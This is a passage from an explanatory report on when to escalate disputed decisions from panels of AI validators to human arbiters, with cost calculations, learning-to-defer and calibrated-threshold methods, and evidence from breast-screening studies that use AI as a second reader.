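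A hospital has to change this rule in two ways. It has to give a miss a greater loss than a false alarm, because a miss does more harm. It also has to let the loss from declining vary, because the arbiter then decides and may also err. Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, and the arbiter has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. For a scan with a posterior probability p of bleeding, the expected losses are as follows.

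| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Clear the scan | 100p |
| Raise the alarm | 5(1−p) |
| Escalate | 1 + 0.05 × 100p + 0.05 × 5(1−p) = 1.25 + 4.75p |

Clearing a scan has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1.3%, and raising the alarm has the lowest when p is above 38.5%. Scans in between go to the arbiter. Without an arbiter, the hospital would raise the alarm whenever p exceeded 4.8%.

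This band excludes a 50% probability of a bleed, where the panel is least sure. At that point, the average loss is 2.5 for an alarm and 3.6 for escalation, mainly because the arbiter would miss some bleeds that an automatic alarm would catch. Escalation reduces the loss most at 4.8%, where the average loss is 4.8 for either clearing the case or raising the alarm, and 1.5 for escalation.

The limits depend heavily on the arbiter's sensitivity and the cost of a review. If the arbiter's sensitivity were 85%, the upper limit would fall from 38.5% to 19%. If a review cost 3 instead of 1, the band would shrink to 3.4–17.9%, and at a cost above 4.3 no scan would be worth escalating. The calculation assumes that the posterior is calibrated and that the arbiter errs independently of the panel.

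For the three validators with 80% accuracy from the first example, these costs lead to the following decisions.

| Votes for bleeding | Outpatients (base rate 5%) | Inpatients (15%) | Emergency (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 1 of 3 | Clear | Escalate | Escalate |
| 2 of 3 | Escalate | Alarm | Alarm |
| 3 of 3 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

### Simpler triggers

Many systems escalate on a simpler signal than expected cost.

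| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior within a band | Cases where a review is worth its cost | Errors to which the panel gives an extreme posterior |
| Small vote margin | Close votes | Lopsided votes where an error would be very costly |
| Any disagreement | Every error that at least one validator avoids | Unanimous errors |
| Unfamiliar input | Cases unlike those the validators were tested on, even if all of them agree | Hard cases that look ordinary |

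In the emergency department, escalating every split vote would send 480 of 1,000 scans to the arbiter, compared with 298 under the cost rule. The extra 182 scans each have two votes for bleeding. Raising the alarm on all of them would add 336 to the total cost through false alarms, whereas reviewing them would add 775, mostly because the arbiter would wrongly clear about six patients who are bleeding. Among outpatients, the two rules have almost the same total cost (792 and 787), but escalating every split vote requires 480 reviews and the cost rule requires 110.

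On a panel of three, every split is two to one, so a margin trigger is the same as a disagreement trigger. On a larger panel, a margin trigger escalates fewer cases but still doesn't depend on which side is ahead. With nine independent validators, the posterior probability of bleeding on an emergency scan is 63% if the vote is five to four for bleeding and 9.7% if it is five to four against, and only the second scan is worth a review.

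The unfamiliar-input trigger is the only one of the four that can escalate a confident, unanimous verdict. For example, a new type of scanner might cause every validator to make the same mistake. One way to detect unfamiliar scans is to measure how far each new scan is from earlier labelled scans in a model's internal representation. The trigger works best when added to a posterior band, since a familiar scan can still be hard to read.

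### When the arbiter cannot change the outcome

A review is wasted if the system would make the same decision whatever the arbiter answered. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *CauTion*, a method for working out from data which variables influence which others. Several algorithms vote on whether each pair of variables is linked, and a language model serves as the arbiter for disputed pairs. The combined score for a link is

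The combined score for a link is (1 − α) × the algorithms' weighted share of votes for the link + α × the language model's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no).

The number α is the share of trust placed in the language model. If one side leads the algorithms' vote by a margin m, an opposing answer from the language model can overturn that lead only if α exceeds (1 − α) × m. The system therefore consults the language model only when m is at most α/(1 − α). In a two-to-one split among equally reliable algorithms, m is one third, so consulting the language model cannot change the result if α is below 25%.

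To calculate α, Peng and colleagues cube the amount by which each source's accuracy exceeds 50%. If the language model is 65% accurate and the algorithms are 75% accurate, α is 18%, so the language model could never overturn a two-to-one split. They have no labels, so they estimate the language model's accuracy on 30 pairs that all the algorithms agreed on. This assumes that the model is just as reliable on disputed pairs, which seems optimistic because those are probably harder.

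The same reasoning applies to a human arbiter. In the hospital example, the arbiter's answer multiplies or divides the odds of bleeding by 19, so it can move the posterior across the 4.8% cut-off only if the posterior starts between 0.26% and 48.7%. The cost rule gives the same limits when reviews are free. The pivotal-vote rule therefore removes reviews that cannot help, but some of the remaining reviews still cost more than they save.

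### Learning to defer

So far we have assumed that the expert is equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide these cases itself, despite its low confidence. The paper calls this approach learning to defer. It shows that the older framework, which has a fixed penalty for passing a decision to the expert, is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every case.

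In the simplest version, the system sends a case to a human expert when its score falls between two thresholds. A more flexible version also uses the content of the case, so it can learn which kinds of case the expert handles well.

Mozannar and Sontag show that when all errors are equally serious and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. If reviews have a cost, the expert's probability of being right must exceed the model's by at least that cost, measured as a fraction of the loss from an error. If the model is 90% likely to be right and the expert 98%, deferring is worthwhile when a review costs less than 8% of the loss from an error. If the model is 70% likely to be right and the expert 65%, the model should decide, even though it has a 30% chance of being wrong.

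Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training case, the system is rewarded for choosing the true label and, if the expert was right, also for deferring. Joint training lets a simple classifier specialize. In a constructed example, the expert is perfect on one group of cases that the classifier cannot separate well. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may do badly on each, but a jointly trained one can defer on the expert's group and learn only the other.

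A hospital that buys finished validators usually cannot retrain them. It can still separately estimate how likely the panel and the arbiter are to be right, then compare the estimates to decide whether to escalate. This gives the correct rule if both estimates are accurate, but the hospital needs a record of the arbiter's answers to many cases whose true answers are known.

### Several experts with limited time

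With several experts, the system also has to choose which one to ask. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can make the trained system less accurate, even though it could in principle ignore them and do no worse.

The problem arises because training gives separate credit for deferring to each expert who was right. If the true label is A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%, and there is one expert who is 90% accurate, A receives 0.8/1.9 = 42% of the total credit and B receives 11%. With ten such experts, the total grows from 1.9 to 10, so A's share falls to 8% and B's to 2%. The gap between A and B, which the classifier has to learn from, shrinks from 32 percentage points to 6.

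Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was 85% accurate on five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As they added experts for more breeds, the classifier got worse, and eventually so did the whole system. Their remedy gives credit for deferring to only one expert per training case, the one the system currently ranks highest among those who were right. The problem arises in joint training, so it would not affect a hospital that keeps a separate record for each radiologist.

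Experts may also lack the time to review every case that the cost rule selects. The hospital should then rank cases by how much harm a review would prevent. In the example, a review prevents an average of 3.8 units of harm on an emergency or inpatient scan with one vote for bleeding, and 3.1 on an outpatient scan with two. The hospital should therefore drop reviews of the outpatient scans first, although their posterior of 17% is the highest of the three. It can get the same result by raising the assumed cost of a review until the escalated cases fit the available time.

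Assigning cases is harder when experts differ in capacity and strengths. In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) describe DeCCaF, a method by Alves and colleagues that considers how many cases each expert can take and how serious each type of error is. Bary, Macq and Petit also note that overwork causes mistakes, so an arbiter's accuracy may fall if too many cases arrive.

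### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The cost rule needs an accurate posterior, and panels with shared errors often produce one that is too extreme. Several methods therefore use confidence only to rank cases. They then use labelled cases to set the threshold, so that errors among the automatic decisions stay below a chosen limit. This works even if the validators are not independent, because their shared errors appear in the labelled cases and reduce the number of cases the system may decide alone.

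*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this to language models that pick the better of two texts, where the right answer is the one most human annotators chose. For an error limit of 10%, the procedure works as follows.

1. Collect a calibration set, such as 500 cases with human labels, and record the model's confidence in each.
2. Start with a very high confidence threshold and count the cases above it and the errors among them.
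3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this count. With 14 errors in 200 cases, the observed rate is 7% and the upper bound is just under 10%.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound first exceeds 10%.
5. Decide new cases automatically if their confidence reaches the threshold, and escalate the rest.

The true error rate among accepted cases is below the limit with a probability of at least 90% over the random choice of the calibration set. Trying many thresholds does not weaken this guarantee, because their order is fixed and the search stops at the first failure. The starting threshold must accept at least 22 calibration cases, because with only 21, the upper bound on the error rate is above 10% even if there are no errors.

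Jung and colleagues first escalate uncertain cases to stronger models, each with its own confidence threshold, and leave a case undecided if no model is confident enough. A hospital would send such cases to the arbiter. With a target of 90% agreement with humans on summaries, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4, with a threshold based on the observed error rate and without the safety margin, decided 57.7% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

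Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a less strict condition. They ask a model to compare two texts in both orders and average the results. If its preference for one text is 90% in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 60%, so the case counts as uncertain. To set the threshold for a 10% error limit, they score the accepted calibration cases, subtracting 0.1 for each correct answer and adding 0.9 for each error. They choose the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower, which leaves room for the next case to be an error.

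Under this rule, 200 accepted cases may include up to 19 errors, compared with 14 under Jung and colleagues' rule. SCOPE allows more errors because its limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can yield a threshold with a higher error rate. In tests with four models on three datasets, average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%, and the models decided between 25% and 98% of cases automatically. With a 5% limit, the weakest and largest models decided only 2% to 7% of cases on one dataset, so a strict limit can leave almost all cases to people.

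Bary and colleagues' method suits panels with many possible answers and several experts. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones.

1. On labelled cases, measure how unusual the true answer looks to the model, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gives it.
2. Choose a cut-off that nearly all the true answers meet, such as 99% of them.
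3. For a new case, list every answer that meets the cut-off.
4. If the list has one answer, accept it. Otherwise, ask the expert with the best record of telling the listed answers apart.

If the list contains two tumour types, the case goes to the expert who distinguishes those two best, even if another expert is better overall. No retraining is needed when an expert leaves. On small everyday images, the method reached up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for the model alone and 99.0% for the most accurate annotator available for each image. However, at that setting, which Bary and colleagues chose for its accuracy, it sent 63% of the images to people. They report an elevenfold reduction in workload, but this is per expert consulted and comes largely from spreading the work over more people.

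| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Errors among accepted cases stay below the limit, with a chosen probability over calibration sets | Calibration and new cases are independent draws from the same source |
| Badshah and colleagues | Errors among accepted cases stay within the limit on average over calibration sets | Calibration and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information |
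| Bary and colleagues | The list contains the true answer with the chosen probability | The same exchangeability |

The guarantee limits how often the list omits the true answer, but not how often the final decision is wrong. If lists omit the true answer in 1% of cases and 30% of cases have a one-answer list, up to 3.3% of the answers accepted from one-answer lists could be wrong. The guarantee also does not cover the experts' mistakes.

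When positives are rare, an overall error limit has the same weakness as overall accuracy, because a system that clears every outpatient scan could satisfy a 5% limit. A hospital should set separate limits for misses among cleared scans and for false alarms among automatic alarms. Even then, a guarantee that holds across all scans may fail for a subgroup, such as children, and a new scanner can invalidate its assumptions. Jung and colleagues calibrated on texts from some models and tested on texts from others, and their targets still held in over 90% of splits, but that is a fairly mild change.

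### What disagreement reveals about a case

Escalating disputed cases works best if experts know the answer when the classifiers do not, but often the case is hard for both. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models classify the same texts. They measured how divided the models were on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 0.5 (evenly split). In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models' average score was 0.075 on texts that the three people classified unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. The other seven studies showed a similar difference.

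Jung and colleagues' system also tended to leave undecided the cases on which people disagreed more. An average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases that the system decided.

An arbiter is therefore probably less accurate on escalated cases than on ordinary ones. The 95% in the cost rule example should describe the arbiter's performance on the scans that would be escalated. If sensitivity on those scans were 85%, a rule that assumed 95% would escalate too many of them. The effect may be weaker for scans, because the studies used texts, many of which have no single right answer.

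*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tries to separate cases where a language model lacks knowledge from cases where experts themselves are divided. The model predicts how a group of experts would answer. The method counts this prediction as a certain number of expert labels and adds the labels already collected. Suppose the combined estimate is an even split for two cases, one already labelled by 100 experts and the other by none. Another label would hardly change the estimate for the first case but could change the estimate for the second considerably. A trigger based on total uncertainty would still give both cases the same priority.

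Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled. When people added another label to the top-ranked tenth of cases, ranking by the model's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error in the predicted distribution of answers, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. But choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so the more elaborate method has yet to show a clear advantage on real data. The method is also designed to improve the predicted distribution of answers, whereas a hospital has to reach a decision even on an ambiguous scan.

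Lail notes that *LLM performance predictors*, a 2026 paper on content moderation by Bachar and colleagues, handles the distinction only through flags that the model reports about itself. Such flags need testing before anyone relies on them. In one of Lail's experiments, a language model predicted rolls of weighted dice. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 with no information about the weighting and 0.4 with a vague hint, although its errors were about equally large in both cases.

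Escalation can also reveal that the classifiers' instructions are unclear. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early version of the instructions. Experts labelled some of the most disputed remarks and explained their reasoning, and a language model used this feedback to rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, the models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with instructions that experts had revised over six months. The experts who gave the feedback spent only a few hours on it, but they already knew the task, so others may need longer. Still, asking experts to record their reasons lets one review improve decisions on many later cases.

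### Auditing unanimous cases

A rule that escalates cases only when the classifiers disagree misses every unanimous error. A rule that escalates cases whose posterior probability falls in a middle band usually misses them too, because a unanimous vote tends to produce an extreme posterior. The remedy is to have experts check a random sample of unanimous cases, whatever their posterior.

If about 300 random audits of unanimous cases find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate among such cases is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the probability of finding no errors in n audits would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. This result is a special case of the upper bound that Jung and colleagues use. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits without an error.

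For the hospital, a 1% limit on the error rate of unanimous "clear" votes would be just strict enough, since reviewing a scan is worthwhile only when the probability of bleeding is at least 1.3%. Unanimous votes for bleeding need their own sample, because a mixed sample could hide a high error rate in the smaller group.

A good panel can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 audits without an error. If the audit finds one error, the sample has to include about 473 cases to support the same 1% limit. The hospital should fix the sample size in advance so that it does not keep auditing until the result looks good. A bad panel is easier to detect. The nine language models discussed earlier were wrong on 9% of their unanimous answers, so 20 audits would have had about an 85% chance of finding at least one error.

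The auditors must be more accurate than an ordinary reviewer. An expert with 95% specificity would wrongly report bleeding on about 15 of 299 clear scans, making a perfect panel appear to have missed many bleeds. So each apparent error needs a second reading, a further test or a check of what later happened to the patient. Auditors should not know how the panel voted, since that could influence their reading.

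Audits also give the hospital some of the labelled ordinary cases it needs to keep the validators' weights up to date. Nakamura and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers review a random sample of texts in addition to those on which models disagree.

### Reviews required by law

Sometimes the law requires human review no matter how confident the system is. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

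This requirement does not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes biometrics among those uses. For high-risk AI built into products covered by Annex I, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The two-person requirement does not cover systems that read medical scans.

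Requiring two reviewers to confirm a match protects mainly against false matches. If each reviewer confirms 95% of true matches and 5% of false ones, and they err independently, both will confirm about 90% of the true matches but only 0.25% of the false ones. When both look at the same blurred photograph, they will probably make some of the same errors, so they will both confirm more of the false matches.

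## How well human arbitration works

The best evidence on human arbitration comes from breast screening. The UK's National Health Service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years. Two trained readers each assess the mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Xi and Golden (2026) explain in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that local rules then determine which cases go to arbitration. Some centres send only cases where the readers disagree, while others send every case that either reader wants to recall.

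Screening programmes see the same women again years later, so researchers can compare an arbiter's verdict with any cancer diagnosed later. This makes screening the best-measured example of sending a split vote to a human. But the studies pair one AI with one human reader, so the arbiter chooses between a colleague's opinion and a machine's, and may not weigh the two alike. The results may apply only partly to a panel made up entirely of AI validators, because its arbiter would have no colleague's opinion to consider.

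### An AI in place of the second reader

The most direct test is *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, March 2026), which compared two arms using the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres. The human arm used the original decisions of the first and second readers. In the AI arm, Google's mammography AI replaced the second reader. The researchers excluded 4,398 women, mostly because the AI could not process their images, which left 45,602.

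Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases the centres' own rules would have sent to arbitration. Each pair saw the current mammogram, the previous one, if any, and the first reader's notes. They also saw either the second reader's notes or the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

The study counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months. Of the 723 women diagnosed, 352 had cancers found at the original screening, 136 had interval cancers, which caused symptoms before the next screening, and 235 had cancers found at the next screening. Sensitivity looks low in this study because the original screening did not find about half of the cancers, some of which may not have been visible at the time. In the table, "before" means that a recall by either reader counts as a recall.

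| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

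After arbitration, the AI arm met the study's main goal of being no more than five percentage points worse than the human arm on sensitivity and specificity. It found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Arbitration reduced false alarms, as intended, but also dismissed some cancers. In the AI arm, the pairs removed about 3,900 false alarms and dismissed 117 cancers, or 33 false alarms for each cancer. In the human arm, they removed about 2,300 false alarms and dismissed 56 cancers, or 42 for each cancer.

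Arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that the original screening missed, compared with 51 in the human arm. Afterwards the counts were 31 and 21. In a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had estimated that replacing the second reader with the same AI would raise cancer detection by about 18% to 20%. But that study included no arbitration, so it could only count the cancers that would reach arbitration or a clinic. A simulation that leaves out the arbiters can badly overestimate the benefit of an additional validator.

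### How much reading time it saves

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of screening reads, from 91,204 to 45,602, but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and 22% at the one that arbitrates every recall. According to Kelly and colleagues, human second readers at both centres could see the first reader's decision. That probably kept disagreements between human readers rare and made the AI's independent votes look more disruptive by comparison.

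Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI arm needed 40% less reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five single reads. This figure is the time saved as a share of the time spent on screening reads alone. If the baseline also includes the human arm's arbitrations, the saving is 34%. Including the women whose images still need two human readers lowers it to about 31%. Kelly and colleagues found a similar saving of 32.1% across five services, with 46.4% fewer screening reads and 60.3% more arbitrations.

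The factor of five comes from a 2005 study, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single read took 25. The 34% saving would fall to 22% if an arbitration took as long as ten reads, and would disappear only if it took as long as about 25. Some services let radiographers, the staff who take the images, do screening reads but not arbitrations, so the staff who save time may not be the ones who do the extra arbitrations.

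### The 93 cancers that arbiters dismissed

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 cancers that the pairs dismissed in the AI arm. The original screening had found 13 of these 93, the next screening found 52, and 28 were interval cancers. Xi and Golden, who work at Google, say that the arbiters mistakenly overruled correct recalls, and they call for more trust among experts and better explanations from the AI. But a recall counts as correct here if the AI flagged a woman who was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, whether or not the AI had found the cancer.

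Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked only other places in 36 of these women, only the cancer in 24, and the cancer plus at least one wrong spot in 20. The remaining four had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one and missed another. An arbiter who dismisses a mark because the tissue there is healthy has judged that mark correctly, even if there is a tumour elsewhere.

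Some of these flags may have been correct by chance. The AI flagged about 7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. At that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers by chance alone, but it flagged about 105.

The arbiters also had information that the AI did not use. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A spot that has not changed in three years is usually reassuring, but for these women that may have been misleading.

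The pairs overruled the AI on 2,400 women, of whom 3.9% had cancer within 39 months. That is more than twice the 1.6% rate among all women in the study, so a dismissed flag still had some predictive value. Recalling all 2,400 would have produced about 25 false alarms for each woman with cancer, compared with four among the women the AI arm did recall. Many of the additional examinations would also have started in the wrong place.

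Most of the 93 dismissals therefore look more like responses to weak evidence than plain mistakes. The clearest errors are the dismissals of the 13 cancers found at the original screening, because other readers had recalled those women from the same images. In the human arm, which involved no AI, the arbitrating pairs also dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found.

The hardest cases to judge are the 48 in which the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer. The arbiters saw boxes without scores, so they could not tell a strong suspicion from one that barely reached the threshold. Wrong boxes may also have distracted them, since the 93 cases averaged 1.27 wrong boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

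Distrust may also have played a part. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. When the study ended, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Over half said it flagged too many calcifications, which are small calcium deposits that are often harmless.

### How arbiters treat flags from an AI alone

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen that tested arbitration on women who were then actually recalled or cleared. An AI ran in the background while 10,889 women had ordinary double reading. When the AI recommended a recall but the routine process did not, two or three senior readers looked at the case again with the AI's outlines on the images.

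Senior readers reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine screening. An arbiter who could not see the AI's outlines had previously cleared four of those 11 women. The senior readers settled 63% of the reviews within 30 seconds, whereas an ordinary arbitration at the centre takes one to two minutes. They most often dismissed a flag because the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram.

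Two other programmes also recorded what happened to cases that only an AI had flagged. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers a Swedish trial, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the trial's figures. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a German programme that sent these cases to a consensus meeting.

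| Flags from an AI alone | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Sweden | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Germany | 17% | 7% | 1.2 |

The Swedish panels seem to have held the AI to a stricter standard than they held their colleagues. They recalled 14.2% of the women whom a single radiologist had flagged, three times the share for AI-only flags, but only 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. Flags from a single radiologist therefore led to about 0.5 cancer diagnoses per 100 women, half the rate for AI-only flags. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that invasive cancer was also more common among women recalled after an AI-only flag, at 13% compared with 3.07% for those flagged by one radiologist.

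Recalling more of the cases that only the AI flagged would not necessarily have found many more cancers. The German meeting recalled about four times as large a share of these flags as the other two did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. The comparison is rough because the programmes used different AI systems and thresholds. The figures also exclude cancers that surfaced after a dismissal, so they don't measure how many the arbiters missed.

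### How second readers respond to an AI's opinion

A second reader may change an AI's decision because the AI is often wrong or because the reader is more willing to doubt a machine than a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, January 2026) separated these explanations in an experiment. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for the same 220 selected women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the marks of a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists, and could accept, dismiss or add to them. For a random half of the cases, they also learned who had made the marks. Their decision was final, much like that of an arbiter who sees a single vote.

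The final decision was right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI gave the first opinion and for 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But among first opinions that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI. The second readers were more willing to correct the AI than a radiologist, especially when the AI had raised a false alarm.

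This scepticism also did harm. In 13 readings, a second reader dismissed a cancer that the first reader had correctly marked, and all 13 had been marked by the AI. Across the experiment, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 misses. They also turned 68 of 1,314 correct first opinions into errors.

The radiologists corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who the first reader was, and in 13.6% when they did not. Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosing the AI's role encourages scrutiny. But the figures seem to combine AI and human first readers, so they do not isolate the effect of knowing that the marks came from a machine.

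### What the arbiter should see

No study here randomly assigned whether arbiters saw the votes, so the evidence on showing them is indirect. The four Aberdeen cases that an arbiter had first cleared suggest that an AI's outlines can draw attention to something people overlooked. But the senior readers also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes, which may explain part of the difference.

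Seeing the validators' votes can also lead an arbiter to the wrong answer. Suppose three validators, each 80% accurate, split two to one on some scans. The majority is right on 80% of these scans, and an arbiter working alone would be right on 90%. If the arbiter adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time, the arbiter's accuracy falls to 87%.

A sensible compromise is for arbiters to record a judgement from the images alone, then look at the votes and marks before recording a final judgement. The hospital can then check how often arbiters change their minds after seeing the votes, and whether the changes are for the better. Warren and colleagues' pairs looked at the images first but recorded a decision only after seeing everything.

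Warren and colleagues also suggest showing the type of abnormality the AI suspects and a confidence figure for each box. Neither idea has been properly tested yet, and an inflated confidence figure could mislead an arbiter as easily as it distorts a weighted vote.

### One arbiter or several

Each additional arbiter reduces the time the AI saves. In a workflow that de Vries and colleagues partly simulated, the AI serves as the second reader when both it and the first reader decide against a recall, and arbiters review the AI's extra flags. This workflow would reduce the number of human reads by 31% with one arbiter per extra flag, 25% with two and 19% with three. Neither this study nor Warren and colleagues' measured whether more arbiters make better decisions.

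In theory, a second arbiter mainly shifts the balance between misses and false alarms. Suppose each arbiter has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and they err independently. If either of two arbiters can order a recall, sensitivity rises to 98% but specificity falls to 81%. If both must agree, sensitivity falls to 72% and specificity rises to 99%. A majority vote of three arbiters improves on a single arbiter in both, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 97%. Shared errors would make the real gain smaller.

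### Expert as voter or final judge

A hospital with little expert time can save some of it, without losing accuracy, by having the expert read only the scans on which validators disagree. Suppose three independent validators are each 80% accurate, the expert is 95% accurate, and the two possible answers are equally likely. If the expert votes on every scan with a log-odds weight, only a unanimous panel can outvote the expert, and the combined decision is right 96.8% of the time. Accuracy is the same if the expert reads and decides only the split scans, because the expert's vote never changes a unanimous result. The expert then reads 480 of every 1,000 scans.

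When validators share errors, the final judge loses some of this advantage. In the earlier model, where all three follow a shared signal on 30% of scans, their unanimous verdicts are wrong 9.9% of the time. An expert who read every scan should then overrule even a unanimous panel, and would be right 95% of the time. If the expert decides only the 336 split scans, the panel's accuracy rises to 91.8%, compared with 89.5% if the expert read 336 randomly chosen scans instead.

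Abramowitz and colleagues studied a judge who sets the weight of each voter instead of deciding cases. The judge estimates a voter's accuracy by how often they would agree. Even a mediocre judge can help, because this estimate ranks the voters correctly as long as the judge is right more than half the time. In one example, five voters have accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and a simple majority is right 82% of the time. Weights set by a judge who is only 60% accurate raise this to 89.8%, almost the 90% that ideal weights would achieve.

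They also simulated taking one person off a panel of five to serve as the judge. When the members' accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, five equal voters were right 89.7% of the time, and four voters with a judge were right 91.3% of the time. For most other evenly spread ranges, replacing a voter with a judge lowered accuracy. A judge who is worse than chance is particularly damaging because this reverses everyone's weights. Using more than one judge rarely helped.

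These results apply best to groups that have no record of their members' accuracy, such as the reviewers for a scientific conference. A hospital with labelled scans can measure its validators' accuracy directly, so it does not need an expert to guess their weights. The simulations also leave out judges who are more competent than the voters, and a hospital's expert would usually be more competent.

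### When experts disagree with one another

An arbiter's verdict settles a case but is not always correct. In *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), five astronomers classified 15 alerts, which are automatic notices that something in the sky has changed. Each astronomer used three small images and some measurements to label an alert as a supernova, an active galactic nucleus, a variable star, an asteroid, a false detection or "don't know".

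The astronomers did not unanimously choose the reference answer on any of the 15 alerts. A majority chose it on four alerts and chose a different answer on another four. On the remaining seven, no answer got three votes. Individual astronomers matched the reference on between two and seven alerts, so a single arbiter's verdict would have depended heavily on who was on duty.

With only 15 alerts, a rate of four in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The reference answers come from an automatic classification pipeline, so some mismatches may be errors in those answers. The astronomers also had only the first detection of each object, without a record of how its brightness later changed.

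This evidence doesn't imply that radiologists disagree as much, but a hospital can check by having two arbiters separately review some of its disputed scans. If their verdicts often differ, the hospital should not treat either arbiter's verdict as the true answer when it grades its validators.

### Weights learned from disputed cases

Arbitration produces a steady supply of labelled cases, but using them to update the validators' weights can make those weights badly wrong, even if the arbiter never errs. Suppose validators A and B err independently and are 90% and 80% accurate. Out of 1,000 scans, they agree on 740 and are both right on 720 of those. They disagree on the other 260, where A is right on 180 (69%) and B on 80 (31%).

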